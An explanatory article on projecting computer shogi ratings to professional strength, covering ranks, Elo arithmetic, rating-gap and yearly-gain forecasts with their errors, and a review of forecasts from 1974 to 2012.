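# Projecting computer shogi ratings forward to professional strength

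## Shogi ranks, professional players and the Elo rating scale

Shogi, or Japanese chess, is a board game with a professional circuit in Japan. Computer programs have played it since 1974, and for most of that time people have tried to predict when a program would beat the best humans. In April 2017 the program Ponanza won an official game against the reigning Meijin, the holder of the most prestigious professional title. Before then, a simple way to estimate the date was to divide the rating gap (the rating of the strongest humans minus that of the strongest program) by the yearly gain (the rating points the best program gained in a year). This calculation requires first deciding which humans to count and what a rating point means.

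### The game, and why it was hard for computers

Yasuhito Kawano, who wrote a program for solving shogi mating problems, dates the game to around the fourteenth century. Each player starts with twenty pieces on a 9 by 9 board and tries to checkmate the other's king. Most of the pieces are weaker than their chess counterparts, and there is no queen. The big difference from chess is that players keep the pieces they capture "in hand" and can later use them as their own. Instead of moving a piece on the board, a player may "drop" a captured piece on an empty square. A few drops are illegal, such as one that creates a doubled pawn or gives mate with a pawn, but a player may drop any other piece to give check or mate.

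Drops increase the number of legal moves in shogi. In *Some properties of Shogi (Japanese chess) as a game*, Matsubara and Handa (1994) put the average at about 80 per position, compared with about 35 in chess, and found that it exceeds 100 in the endgame. Takizawa reports in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* that the number can exceed 200 when both sides have several pieces in hand.

A program picks its move by looking ahead: it tries a move, the replies to it, and the answers to those, then scores the position at the end of each line. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 1.5 million lines in chess (35 to the fourth power) and about 41 million in shogi (80 to the fourth power). A computer fast enough to look ten moves ahead in chess would look about eight moves ahead in shogi with the same number of positions.

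The chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, twenty years before Ponanza beat the Meijin at shogi. The two moves lost to shogi's larger branching factor explain only part of that delay. Full-width search, which examines every legal move down to some depth, had worked very well in chess, but *Game-tree search algorithm based on realization probability* describes how it could hardly reach top performance in shogi. Most strong shogi programs of the time therefore discarded unpromising moves without examining them, using rules based on shogi knowledge that programmers had to tune at great length. Endgames were a further difficulty. In chess the board empties as pieces are captured, whereas a shogi endgame is usually a race to mate with everything still in play, and losing a rook, one of the two strongest pieces, may not matter at all.

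### From amateur dan to the Meijin

Shogi ranks start in kyū, which count down as a player improves, and continue in dan, which count up. Amateurs and professionals use the same terms for two separate systems, which has caused much confusion about how strong programs were at any given time.

A young player who wants to turn professional has to enter the Shoreikai, the training league of the Japan Shogi Association. Apprentices there hold ranks from 6-kyū up to 3-dan. Even a 6-kyū apprentice is roughly as strong as an amateur of 3-dan to 5-dan. Professional status begins at 4-dan, nine promotions above 6-kyū. The last promotion is the most selective. The 3-dan apprentices play a league twice a year, and normally only the top two in each league become professionals, so about four players a year turn professional by this route. An apprentice who has not reached 4-dan by the age of 26 generally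 has to leave.

"5-dan" can therefore be an amateur or a professional rank, and both appear in Takizawa's paper. He wrote that the best programs in 2004 were at about the level of a very strong amateur, "about 5-dan". The estimate came from Kiyokazu Katsumata, a professional 5-dan. On the rough equivalence above, the programs were somewhere near the entrance to the Shoreikai and had not caught up with Katsumata.

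Women's professionals have a third set of ranks, also in kyū and dan, and their status is separate from that of the professionals discussed here. Until the 1990s, the usual view was that the strongest of them played at about the level of a 1-dan or 2-dan apprentice, and their level has risen since. Beating a women's champion is therefore a different milestone for a program from beating a 4-dan professional.

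Above 4-dan, dan rank is a poor guide to current strength. The ranks go up to 9-dan, and players never lose a rank they have earned. A 4-dan can reach 5-dan by winning a tournament open to all professionals, or by accumulating 100 official wins, however long that takes. A 9-dan may be a title holder in his twenties or a man in his sixties who is long past his peak.

The ranking league for the Meijin title is more informative, because players can fall as well as rise in it. New professionals start in the lowest of its five classes, C2, and work up through C1, B2 and B1 to class A, whose winner challenges the Meijin. In the 2026–27 season, C2 has 59 players and class A has ten. A player's class still lags behind their strength, since they can climb only one class a year. Sōta Fujii, the current Meijin, won his first 29 games as a professional but still had to start in C2.

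The title holders are at the top of professional shogi. There are eight major titles, up from seven before 2017. One player often holds several at once, as Yoshiharu Habu did for much of the period when people were making forecasts about computers.

"Professional strength" can therefore mean matching a newly promoted 4-dan, a player in the middle classes, a class A player or the Meijin. Programs reach these levels in different years. The first active professional to lose to a program in a public match, a 4-dan from class C2, lost in March 2013, and the Meijin lost four years later, in 2017. A forecast of the year programs reach "professional level" is ambiguous by at least that much unless it specifies which professional. From here on, "rating gap" means the gap between programs and the strongest humans.

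### The Elo formula

Ranks cannot be subtracted from one another in any useful way, because nothing guarantees that the step from 4-dan to 5-dan is as large as the step from 8-dan to 9-dan. Elo ratings are built for subtraction. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised them for chess, and they are numbers for playing strength defined so that the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, and the expected score is the average per game over a long series. For a player whose rating is *D* points lower than the opponent's,

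expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

With a gap of 200 points, *D*/400 is 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16. The weaker player should score about 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24%.

| Gap in points | Odds in favour of the stronger player | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 750 | 75 to 1 | 1.3% |

In chess, an expected score combines wins with many draws. Takizawa notes that fewer than 1% of professional shogi games end in a draw, so the last column is effectively the weaker player's chance of winning.

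The 400 in the formula is a convention that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. For a forecast, it matters more that adding rating points multiplies the odds. Suppose A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C. By the formula, A beats B at odds of 3.16 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. A's odds against C are then 3.16 times 3.16, or ten to one, as for any 400-point lead. It therefore makes sense to say that a program is "gaining 100 points a year", because each hundred points multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by about 1.8, whether it starts as a beginner or as a master.

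The last row of the table is close to a published estimate. *Shogi Information*, a web page of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), puts the strongest program "about 700 or 800 point" below the strongest human. The page gives neither the rating list nor the method behind the figure, which is hard to date because the page announces a championship for May 2010 alongside a workshop held in 2002. It also describes the programs as "near the professional" in level. Both statements can be true because professionals vary widely in strength. A program could be close to the lowest professional ranks and still win only about one game in 76 against the strongest player.

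The formula also runs backwards, from results to a gap. If the weaker player scores a fraction *s* of the points, then

*D* = 400 × log₁₀((1 − *s*)/*s*)

Winning one game in three over a long series implies a rating gap of 120 points. Direct matches are least informative about the gap when it is large, which is when a long-range forecaster most wants to know it. A program playing five games against a top professional would lose them all 76% of the time if the true gap were 500 points, and 98% of the time if it were 1,000 points. Five losses therefore barely distinguish the two gaps, although a program that gains 100 points a year would need five more years to close the larger one.

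### Rating pools and the missing official scale

The formula depends only on the rating difference *D*. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 2,800 by itself does not show how strong a player is. Someone has to choose the zero point, and the choice is arbitrary.

A student thesis on professional shogi makes a convenient example of how one gets from game records to ratings. 伊藤 (Itō), in *藤井聡太の強さに関する統計的分析* ("A statistical analysis of Sōta Fujii's strength"), collected 7,116 official games among 52 professionals, Fujii included, up to October 2018. Itō then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired contests. Each player *i* gets a positive strength π_i, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

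π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Writing each strength π as 10^(rating/400) turns the fraction into the Elo formula. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because doubling every π, which adds about 120 points to every rating, leaves every fraction unchanged.

The 52 players in the thesis form a rating pool, a group of players whose ratings are calculated from games among themselves. Most of them came from four ranking classes, but they had met often enough in other tournaments to be rated on one scale. Two players don't need to have played each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

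Without such a chain, ratings from different groups cannot be compared. Suppose a club of beginners and a club of masters never play each other, and each sets its average rating at 1,500. Each club's ratings can accurately predict results between its own members, but a beginner rated 1,700 would still be much weaker than a master rated 1,700.

For a long time, shogi programs and professionals were in a similar position. The programs had played each other in a championship almost every year since 1990, while the professionals played each other in the association's tournaments. Takizawa complained that there was no tradition of games between programs and humans under tournament conditions, so nobody knew exactly how strong the programs were. In October 2005 the association barred professionals from playing computers in public without its permission.

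Another difficulty was that professionals have no official Elo ratings. The association awards dan ranks and runs the leagues, which determine promotions and title challengers. Fans and researchers compile the existing Elo lists for professionals, and each decides which games to include and where to set the zero point. Yamashita (2014), in *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis*, calculated two kinds of rating from game results. Both ranked Habu as the strongest player of the preceding twenty years, so the method does not seem to affect who comes first, though it may well affect how many points separate him from other players. Takatsu, Takada and Hirata, in *How to Estimate the Rating of the Youngest Professional Shogi Player*, examined the difficulties of estimating a rating, using Fujii as their case. His 29 straight wins illustrate one difficulty, which is that an unbeaten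 record alone gives no finite rating because a higher rating always fits it better.

Two rating pools can be put on one scale only if someone plays in both, and the link is more reliable when it rests on more games. For example, the amateur Shōji Segawa, who had left the Shoreikai as a 3-dan on reaching the age limit, won national amateur tournaments and through them qualified for events that included professionals. He won 17 games against professionals and lost 5, which helped persuade the association to give him a special test, and he became a professional in 2005. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference puts him about 210 points above the professionals he faced, but with so few games the 95% margin of error runs from about 30 points to about 430. (These are illustrative calculations from his record, not a published rating.) For a program that gains 100 points a year, a 400-point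 range in the link between the pools would move the forecast date by four years. Researchers who tried to put programs and professionals on one scale, through Internet servers or computer analysis of game records, had to use less direct links than Segawa's games, which he played under the same conditions as his human opponents.

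## How a gap and a yearly gain give a date

Suppose someone has nevertheless put the best program and the strongest humans on one scale. The humans stand *G* points above the program, and the program gains *r* points a year. After *t* years the gap has shrunk to *G* − *rt* points, and it reaches zero when

*t* = *G*/*r*

Adding *t* to the year of measurement gives the parity date, at which the projected rating of the best program equals that of the strongest humans. If the humans are also improving, by *h* points a year, the gap closes more slowly:

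*t* = *G*/(*r* − *h*)

A program that is 600 points behind human players and gains 80 points a year needs seven and a half years to catch them if their ratings stay the same, and ten years if they gain 20 points a year. If they gain as fast as the program, it never catches them.

### The ICGA's gap and its target for 2010

The ICGA page that gives the gap as 700 or 800 points also gives a target year, with programs "being developed to win against a top human player by 2010". Calculating a yearly gain from the gap and the target year also requires a starting year, which the page doesn't give. Its editors, Kentaro Kayama and Tsuyoshi Yamada, evidently worked on it around 2002 and again around the end of 2009.

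The sentence about the gap probably belongs with the older material and dates from 2002 or soon after. The page lists four programs with their authors: IS Shogi, YSS, Shotest and SPEAR. It leaves out Gekisashi and Bonanza, which a list compiled in 2009 would probably have included. Takizawa (2020), in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)*, reports that Gekisashi won its first title at the 12th championship and Bonanza at the 16th, which were held in 2002 and 2006. The page also puts programs at about the level of strong amateurs, which fits the early 2000s better than 2009, since programs had beaten leading amateurs in 2008. It would also have been odd to announce a target of 2010 only a few months ahead, with 700 points still to go. However, the editors could have revised the sentence about the gap separately from the list of programs.

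If it does date from 2002, the programs had eight years to gain about 750 points, or 94 points a year. The two ends of the published range give 88 and 100. A later starting year raises the required gain to 125 points a year from 2004, or 188 from 2006. All of these yearly gains are reconstructions. Kayama and Yamada published a gap and a target year, and nothing on the page suggests that they got the year by dividing. The year may have been a goal that programmers had set themselves.

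Going the other way, from a yearly gain to a date, needs a figure for the gain. The gains in this table are illustrative.

| Yearly gain | Years to close 700 points | Years to close 800 points | Parity date, counting from 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 16 | 2016 to 2018 |
| 100 | 7 | 8 | 2009 to 2010 |
| 150 | 4.7 | 5.3 | about 2007 |

Lowering the assumed gain from 150 to 50 points a year delays the projected date by about ten years, while the 100-point uncertainty in the gap shifts it by two years at most.

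### Finding a yearly gain

The direct way to find the yearly gain is to rate the best program every year and fit a straight line. Chess has a long enough record to try this. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) rates an early version of MacHack at around 1500 in the mid-1960s and Deep Rybka 3 at an estimated 3200 in 2011. That is about 37 points a year, and the paper calls the slope "strikingly linear". At this pace, shogi programs would have needed 20 years to gain 750 points and would have reached parity in 2022. The ICGA target, if it dates from 2002, required shogi programs to improve two and a half times as fast as chess programs had over the long run.

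Another way to estimate the yearly gain is to multiply the rating gain from faster computers by the rate at which computers are improving. In the data behind the 37.6-point average, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points. Deep Blue's developers used a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, which amounts to a tenfold increase about every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that gives about 34 points a year, close to the average gain.

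This also gives a reason to expect a straight line. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, and computing power grows by the same percentage each year, then the rating rises by the same number of points each year. The figure of 242 points probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were improving their programs during the same decades and a fit of ratings against computing power alone includes some of those gains. Even at 242 points, a shogi program relying on hardware alone would have needed a computer about 1,300 times as fast to gain 750 points, so a forecaster who expected that gain in eight years was also expecting programs to improve.

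### How the errors carry through

Take a gap of 750 points with a standard error of 100, and a yearly gain of 100 points with a standard error of 25. Both errors are illustrative. The ICGA's range of 700 to 800 is narrower, but it's hard to see how anyone could have known the gap so precisely when programs and professionals hardly ever played each other. For a quotient of two independent quantities, the relative errors combine approximately as

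σ_t/*t* ≈ √((σ_G/*G*)² + (σ_r/*r*)²) = √((100/750)² + (25/100)²) ≈ 0.28

The forecast is then 7.5 years, with a standard error of about 2.1 years, or 28%. Most of this error comes from uncertainty in the yearly gain. Halving that uncertainty would reduce the standard error to 1.4 years, while halving the uncertainty in the gap would reduce it only to 1.9 years.

Although written as 7.5 ± 2.1 years, the forecast has a wider error on the late side, because the gap is divided by the yearly gain. If the true gain is 75 points a year, parity takes 10 years, which is 2.5 years longer than forecast, while a gain of 125 points shortens the wait by 1.5 years, to 6. The asymmetry is larger at two standard errors, where a gain of 50 points gives 15 years and a gain of 150 gives 5. If the errors in the gap and the yearly gain are both normally distributed, the 95% range is about 4.5 to 15 years, or about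 2007 to 2017 counting from 2002. That range is wide enough to include both the ICGA's target year and the year in which the Meijin lost.

A standard error of 25 points may look pessimistic for a yearly gain, but five years of data would hardly do better. Suppose a forecaster rates the best program once a year for five years, and each rating misses the underlying line by a typical 60 points. (It takes about 33 games against equal opponents to fix a rating that closely.) The standard error of a fitted slope is the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the years from their average. The five years lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from the middle one, and the squares add up to 10, so

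standard error of the slope = 60/√10 ≈ 19 points a year

A fitted gain of 100 points a year thus has a 95% range of about 63 to 137. If the gap is exactly 750 points, parity could be 5.5 to 12 years away. In practice the forecaster would also have to estimate the scatter from the same five points, which widens the range for the gain to about 40 to 160 and the range for parity to between 5 and 19 years. Ten years of ratings would cut the standard error to about 7 points a year, but the gain would have to have stayed constant throughout.

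The formula above treats the errors in the gap and in the yearly gain as independent, but the latest rating affects both. Suppose a lucky tournament has left the newest program's rating 60 points too high. The gap then looks like 690 points, and the fitted gain rises from 100 to 112 points a year, so parity seems 6.2 years away instead of 7.5. An equally unlucky tournament would make it 9.2 years. A forecaster who updates the projection after every championship will therefore see the date shift by a year or more because of luck alone.

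### Parity and a 75% score

At parity the program should score 50% against the strongest humans. People who ask when a computer will beat the best player often mean something more decisive. By the Elo formula, an expected score of 75% requires a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25) ≈ 191 points

which takes almost two more years at 100 points a year. The next table follows an illustrative program that starts 750 points behind and gains 100 points a year.

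| Years from the start | Program's rating minus the humans' | Expected score of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −750 | 1.3% |
| 2 | −550 | 4% |
| 4 | −350 | 12% |
| 5.6 | −191 | 25% |
| 7.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 9.4 | +191 | 75% |
| 11.3 | +382 | 90% |

The program's rating rises steadily, but its results against top players barely change for the first four years and then improve quickly. By the end of those four years, the program has already closed more than half of the rating gap.

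The table also shows why a first win is a poor sign of parity. After 5.6 years the program is still 191 points behind, but it would have a 76% chance of winning at least one game out of five. The ICGA target was to "win against a top human player", with no required frequency. Starting in 2002, a program would have had to gain about 70 points a year to have a 25% chance of winning a single game by 2010, 94 to reach parity, and 118 to score 75%. These differences in yearly gain are as large as the measurement errors.

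### What the projection assumes

A projection of this kind makes five assumptions:

- The program's rating and the humans' ratings are on one common scale.
- The program's yearly gain is constant.
- The strongest humans stay at the same level, or improve at a known rate.
- The ratings apply to the time control at which the program and the humans would meet.
- The forecaster chooses the "best program" in the same way each year.

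Yamashita encountered the problem of the common scale within professional shogi, where women's professionals play mostly among themselves. Ichiyo Shimizu, a long-time women's champion, had scored 65% in 523 games against women and 18% in 163 games against men. When Yamashita gave everyone the same starting rating of 1500, her rating was 1578. When he left out the games between women, it was 1286. He concluded that the higher rating was misleading and lowered the starting rating for women and amateurs to 1074, which brought her rating in the full calculation down to 1286. The error was almost 300 points even though Shimizu had played 163 games against men. Programs and professionals had played each other far less, and at a gain of 100 points a year, an error of that size would move the parity date by about three years.

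A common scale also requires the Elo formula to hold over the whole distance. Direct matches are of little use for measuring a 750-point gap, so forecasters have to add up smaller gaps between intermediate players. If the formula gets each of these wrong by a tenth in the same direction, the total is off by 75 points. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, avoids relying on the formula by estimating the chances of a win, draw or loss from both players' ratings, since these chances may depend on the level of play as well as on the rating difference.

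A constant yearly gain fits the record in shogi less well than the record in chess. Takizawa (2019), in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)*, writes that even the leading programs were weak in the early championships and that they grew stronger rapidly from about 2005. A line fitted to the years before 2005 would therefore have been too shallow. Suppose, with invented figures, that programs were 750 points behind in 2002, gained 50 points a year until 2005 and 150 a year after that. A forecaster in 2005 would have seen 600 points remaining and a gain of 50 a year, and would have predicted parity in 2017. The programs would have reached it in 2009. If progress slowed instead, the predicted date would be too early. Even a close fit to past ratings does not show whether the yearly gain will change.

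Human players' ratings alone cannot show whether the strongest humans were improving. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* points out, if every player improves by the same amount, the rating differences stay the same. Yamashita tried to get around this by having the program Bonanza examine the moves themselves and converting the average size of players' mistakes into a rating. On this measure, Habu's title games around 1996 were 227 points better than those of Yasuharu Ōyama, the dominant player of an earlier generation, around 1964, a gain of about 7 points a year. Setting *h* to 7 lengthens a forecast of 7.5 years to 8.1, so on this evidence the usual assumption of a fixed human level changes the forecast little. Yamashita adds that nobody knows how well Ōyama would have played with modern knowledge.

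A second figure in the same paper gives a much higher value for *h*. The best human rating on Shogi Club 24, an Internet server, rose from 3003 in June 2004 to 3312 in 2012, or about 39 points a year. Probably not all of that was real improvement, since the highest rating on a server can also rise when a stronger player joins or the whole scale drifts. Counting all of it as improvement would stretch the forecast from 7.5 years to 12.3. The figure is still a reason to check before setting *h* to zero, particularly once professionals could study with strong programs.

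The forecaster also has to decide which humans count as the strongest. In Yamashita's ratings for June 2014, Habu was at 1983, the second-ranked player at 1871 and the tenth at 1773. Using the tenth player instead of Habu would shorten the gap by 210 points, or about two years at a gain of 100 points a year. The rating method hardly matters here, since the difference between Habu and the tenth player is 203 points by Yamashita's other method. It matters much more when comparing generations, since Habu's peak was 207 points above Ōyama's by one method and 348 by the other.

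Professionals and programs both play worse with less time. In Yamashita's analysis with Bonanza, moves in one-day title games were on average 103 points weaker than those in two-day title games, and moves in the NHK Cup, a tournament with very short thinking times, were 153 points weaker. Analysis with a second program, GPSFish, gave losses of 108 and 255 points. For a program, thinking for a tenth as long is much like running on a computer a tenth as fast. The gap changes only by the difference between the professionals' loss and the program's, which a forecaster would have to measure. A gap taken from fast games could easily be wrong for a title match by a year's gain or more.

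The best program also changes over time. YSS, Gekisashi, GPS Shogi and Bonkras all won the championship between 2007 and 2011. The highest-rated program each year tends to be a lucky one. Among eight equally strong programs whose ratings each have an error of 60 points, the top-rated one will be overrated by about 85 points on average. This bias largely cancels out of the yearly gain if the forecaster chooses in the same way every year from a similar number of entrants, but it still makes the gap look too small. Hardware can cause a bigger distortion. If the chess figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power carried over to shogi, a program that borrowed a computer ten times as powerful for one event would appear to have made more than two years' progress at 100 points a year.

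### Published projections

This simple calculation seems to have appeared rarely in print. A limited search of Japanese and English computer-shogi papers found no projection that states both a yearly gain and a gap in points, though some posts on SHOGI-L, an email list about shogi, give both. The ICGA page gives the gap and a target but no yearly gain.

The nearest thing to a published projection is reported in Matsubara (2015), *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the end of the computer shogi project"). Matsubara chaired the committee behind the Information Processing Society of Japan's project to beat a top professional. He wrote that, according to an analysis, programs had caught up with the top professionals as of February 2015, citing an August 2014 article by the researcher Yoshiyuki Kotani on whether programs had reached the top human level. Kotani's article appeared six months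 before that date, so the date was apparently a projection. Matsubara's declaration gives neither the yearly gain nor the gap behind it.

The analysis defines its terms more carefully than most forecasts. A top professional is someone who has held several titles, such as Meijin, for at least a few years. A program has caught up if it would probably come out ahead over many games, a standard close to Elo parity and well short of a 75% score. Takizawa's earlier *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (October 2015) likewise rated the top programs as equal to the top humans. Matsubara considered the analysis strong enough to declare the society's aim achieved in effect and end the project, even though no top professional had played a program since the project began.

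## Dates named by programmers and professionals, 1974 to 2012

Most people who named a date for the defeat of the top professionals relied on judgement, without calculating the rating gap or the programs' yearly gain. A calculated projection is worth making only if it is more accurate than their forecasts. Scoring those forecasts requires a date for the defeat, which could reasonably be February 2015, when programs had caught up with the top professionals according to the analysis that Matsubara's declaration cites, or April 2017, when the Meijin lost to Ponanza. The professional Kazuki Kimura, in his lecture *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), said that the Meijin's five hours of thinking time were enough for a human to play at full strength, so a fast time control does not explain the loss.

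### Fifty years to amateur 1-dan

Takizawa's research group wrote the first shogi program in November 1974. Thirty years later, Takizawa recalled a prediction from that time that programs would take about 50 years to reach amateur 1-dan, the level of a good club player. He does not say who made the prediction, and the only reason he gives for it is that shogi seemed so complex. Progress over the next few years was slow. The first game between two programs, one from Osaka University and one from Tamagawa University, took place in 1979 and lasted two months, according to Matsubara's 2015 slides, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How will artificial intelligence change the world?").

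The prediction pointed to 2024. In 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and associate professor at Shizuoka University, judged that the best programs were already a strong 1-dan, which makes the forecast at least 29 years too late. Matsubara's *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional players versus computer shogi"), written in about 2011, also dates the programs' arrival at amateur dan level to the mid-1990s.

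Takizawa gives much of the credit to the Computer Shogi Association, which he and Yoshiyuki Kotani founded in 1986. Its championship drew 6 programs in 1990 and 55 in 2001. As a founder, he was not a neutral judge, and computers also became far faster over those decades. Still, a forecaster in 1974 could not have assumed that dozens of teams would compete every year.

Matsubara also estimated that programs improved by about one dan every two years from the mid-1990s. This fits the other estimates, which put programs at a strong 1-dan in 1995 and about 5-dan in 2004. Matsubara, an amateur 5-dan, found that he seldom beat the programs from about 2005, even though he knew how they worked.

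Projecting this pace forward gives a poor forecast. Amateur 5-dan is roughly the level needed to enter the Shoreikai, nine promotions below professional 4-dan. At two years per promotion, programs at that level in 2004 would have reached professional 4-dan in 2022, but a professional 4-dan lost to a program in 2013. This projection is a reconstruction, not one Matsubara made. Promotions in the Shoreikai may be smaller steps than amateur dan ranks, and the programs began improving faster in about 2005.

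### Habu's answer in 1996

In 1996 Yoshiharu Habu was asked when a computer would beat him, and he answered "2015", 19 years away. Takizawa, who reports the exchange, calls the answer clear but does not report any reasoning for it. At the time, the best programs were around amateur 1-dan, and Deep Blue had not yet won its match against Kasparov.

No program played Habu in a public match in 2015, so his forecast was literally wrong, but it was very accurate about playing strength. In May of that year, Matsubara said that a computer playing in earnest could already win a majority of games against Habu. Habu's date was two years too early if the test is the Meijin's defeat in 2017.

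The literal version is a bad test of a forecast about strength because a match also requires a willing player, the association's permission and usually a sponsor. Matsubara warned in the same slides that programs might overtake the top professionals without ever playing them. He compared this with Othello, where the match between the top human and a program was held so late, in 1997, that the program won overwhelmingly.

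Takizawa thought Habu's date of 2015 was reasonable but saw a lot of work ahead, since Habu would be only 45 then and still at his peak. He suggested that beating Habu might take special hardware like Deep Blue's chess chip. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team had shown interest in designing a shogi chip, but nothing concrete had followed. Takizawa was right to take the date seriously, but programs eventually reached the top on general-purpose processors.

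He also called Habu one of the few professionals who recognised how much programs had improved. Most of Habu's colleagues would presumably have named a later date or none, but Takizawa quotes no one else's answer.

In September 1998, sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published *Computer Shogi Will Come of Age*. Its Japanese title is a question about whether a computer can beat the Meijin, and it describes the article as a professional's view. The English title is more confident, but neither gives a year.

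### An anniversary and a public forecast

The society later chose 2010 as its own target year because it would turn fifty then and wanted an event to mark the anniversary. Matsubara describes going out drinking after a board meeting in 2007 with Hideyuki Nakashima, the society's vice-president, and its secretary-general. He admits that drink played a part in what they decided. They thought a program might beat a top professional in 2010 if programmers pooled their efforts and the society supplied fast computers.

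The board approved the project in early 2008. A program was to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top professional, ideally Habu, in 2010. Then a likely sponsor pulled out and the financial crisis made it impossible to find another. Only the game against a women's professional took place, in October 2010, when the project's program Akara 2010 beat Ichiyo Shimizu.

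The match against a top professional did not happen for financial reasons, but the programs were probably not ready for it either. Even in 2011 and 2012, informed estimates put them at the level of ordinary professionals. The society and the ICGA both set a target of 2010, which was five years too early if programs caught up in 2015, and seven years too early if the test is the Meijin's defeat in 2017.

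Before the Shimizu game, Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95% chance of winning. Privately he thought the chance was about 75%, and he later explained that he had tried to sound bullish because he was responsible for the computer side. By the Elo formula, a 75% chance corresponds to a lead of 191 points and a 95% chance to 511, a difference of 320 points, or more than three years' progress at 100 points a year. Other public forecasts by people with a side in the contest may be just as distorted, and professionals had their own reasons to sound confident. Akara's win does not show which estimate was more accurate, since a single win is likely under either.

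Shortly after that game, Matsubara predicted that programs would be able to beat a top professional by 2015 at the latest. He gave no calculation. He was right if programs caught up in February 2015, but he also wrote the declaration that they had. The Meijin's defeat is a more independent check, and it came two years after his deadline.

### Watanabe and Ito on the programs' strength

Akira Watanabe held the Ryūō title, one of the most important in shogi, when he beat Bonanza in a public game in March 2007. In June 2008 he reportedly told the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* that he expected to keep beating shogi software for another ten years. The remark usually appears without any reasoning, and its exact wording is uncertain because most reports of it are second-hand.

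Opinions of the programs' strength varied widely at that time. Kunihito Hoki, who wrote Bonanza, rated shogi programs a little above amateur 5-dan in his slides *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search"), from about 2008. In the same year, Iida wrote in *コンピュータ囲碁とゲーム情報学* ("Computer Go and game informatics") that programs were improving rapidly and closing in on the Meijin.

Watanabe did not play in the Denou-sen, the public matches between professionals and programs that began in 2012, so those matches were not a direct test of his claim. If he meant that programs would not overtake players like him before mid-2018, his estimate was about three years too late measured against the 2015 date and about one year too late against the 2017 date.

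Watanabe and the programmer Eiki Ito later assessed how strong the programs already were. *Shōgi showdown for supercomputer* (Otake, 2011) profiled Ito ten weeks before his program Bonkras was due to play Kunio Yonenaga, a retired former Meijin. In 2011 Ito put the best programs at the level of professionals in the lower to middle classes. In the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* in 2012, Watanabe estimated their level at professional 4-dan and said that the computer sometimes found moves for him.

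A programmer and a leading professional had thus arrived at similar levels, though both levels may have been a little low. In April 2013 a program beat a class A professional, although it ran on more than 600 computers. 古作 (Kosaku), in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("The influence of shogi AI's progress on the choice of openings in official games"), judges that several programs were already approaching the top human level in April 2011. But Kosaku was writing with a decade of hindsight, and "approaching" could mean a gap of several hundred points.

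The table compares the forecasts about top professionals with the two candidate dates.

| Made in | Forecaster | Date forecast | Error if programs caught up in 2015 | Error if the Meijin's loss in 2017 is the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Habu | 2015 | none | 2 years too early |
| 2007 | Matsubara and Nakashima | 2010 | 5 years too early | 7 years too early |
| 2008 | Watanabe (as reported) | not before 2018 | 3 years too late | 1 year too late |
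| about 2011 | Matsubara | 2015 at the latest | none | 2 years too early |

### Whether Habu was skilled or lucky

Habu's forecast is the only one in the table made more than ten years ahead. No other forecast is more accurate measured against the 2015 date, and only Watanabe's is more accurate measured against the 2017 date, by one year. However, 2015 is a round number, which makes a lucky guess more likely. As an illustration, if forecasters think in steps of five years and expect the event between 2000 and 2025, they have six years to choose from, and one choosing at random would pick 2015 about 17% of the time. Among ten such forecasters, there is an 84% chance that at least one would pick it. Habu's success would mean very little if people had searched through many old answers after 2015 and quoted the best one.

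Takizawa quoted Habu's answer in his survey of computer shogi up to 2004, about a decade before anyone could know whether it was right, so it did not first come to notice for being correct. Takizawa was interested in Habu as the best human player. A lucky guess would still have had a one-in-six chance of being right. If a skilled forecaster would choose the right five-year mark half the time, the correct answer favours skill over luck by three to one. That is some evidence of skill, but a single forecast can't provide much more.

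Experts' predictions about chess had been far less accurate. Matsubara recalls that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, claimed in the 1950s that a program would beat the world champion within ten years, and that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said in the 1960s that it would never happen. Simon was about three decades too early, and Deep Blue's victory proved Dreyfus wrong. Habu's prediction was also more accurate than a simple analogy with chess. Matsubara says work on computer shogi began 25 years after work on computer chess. Adding 25 years to the date of Deep Blue's victory gives 2022, which is five to seven years too late, and nobody could have made that calculation until a year after Habu answered.

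Habu's forecast does not show whether he had a good method. In 1996 he could not have known about Bonanza, which Hoki decided to write only in the summer of 2004, after coming across the literature on computer chess. Hoki then adapted ideas from his research on controlling chemical reactions so that the program could learn to evaluate positions. Programs began to improve much faster around then. If Habu had simply extended the pace of the 1990s, his date should have been too late, as the projection from dan ranks was. Either he expected progress to speed up, or he overestimated how fast programs were already improving and the later acceleration offset the error.

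## Handicap games against a professional, 2003 to 2008

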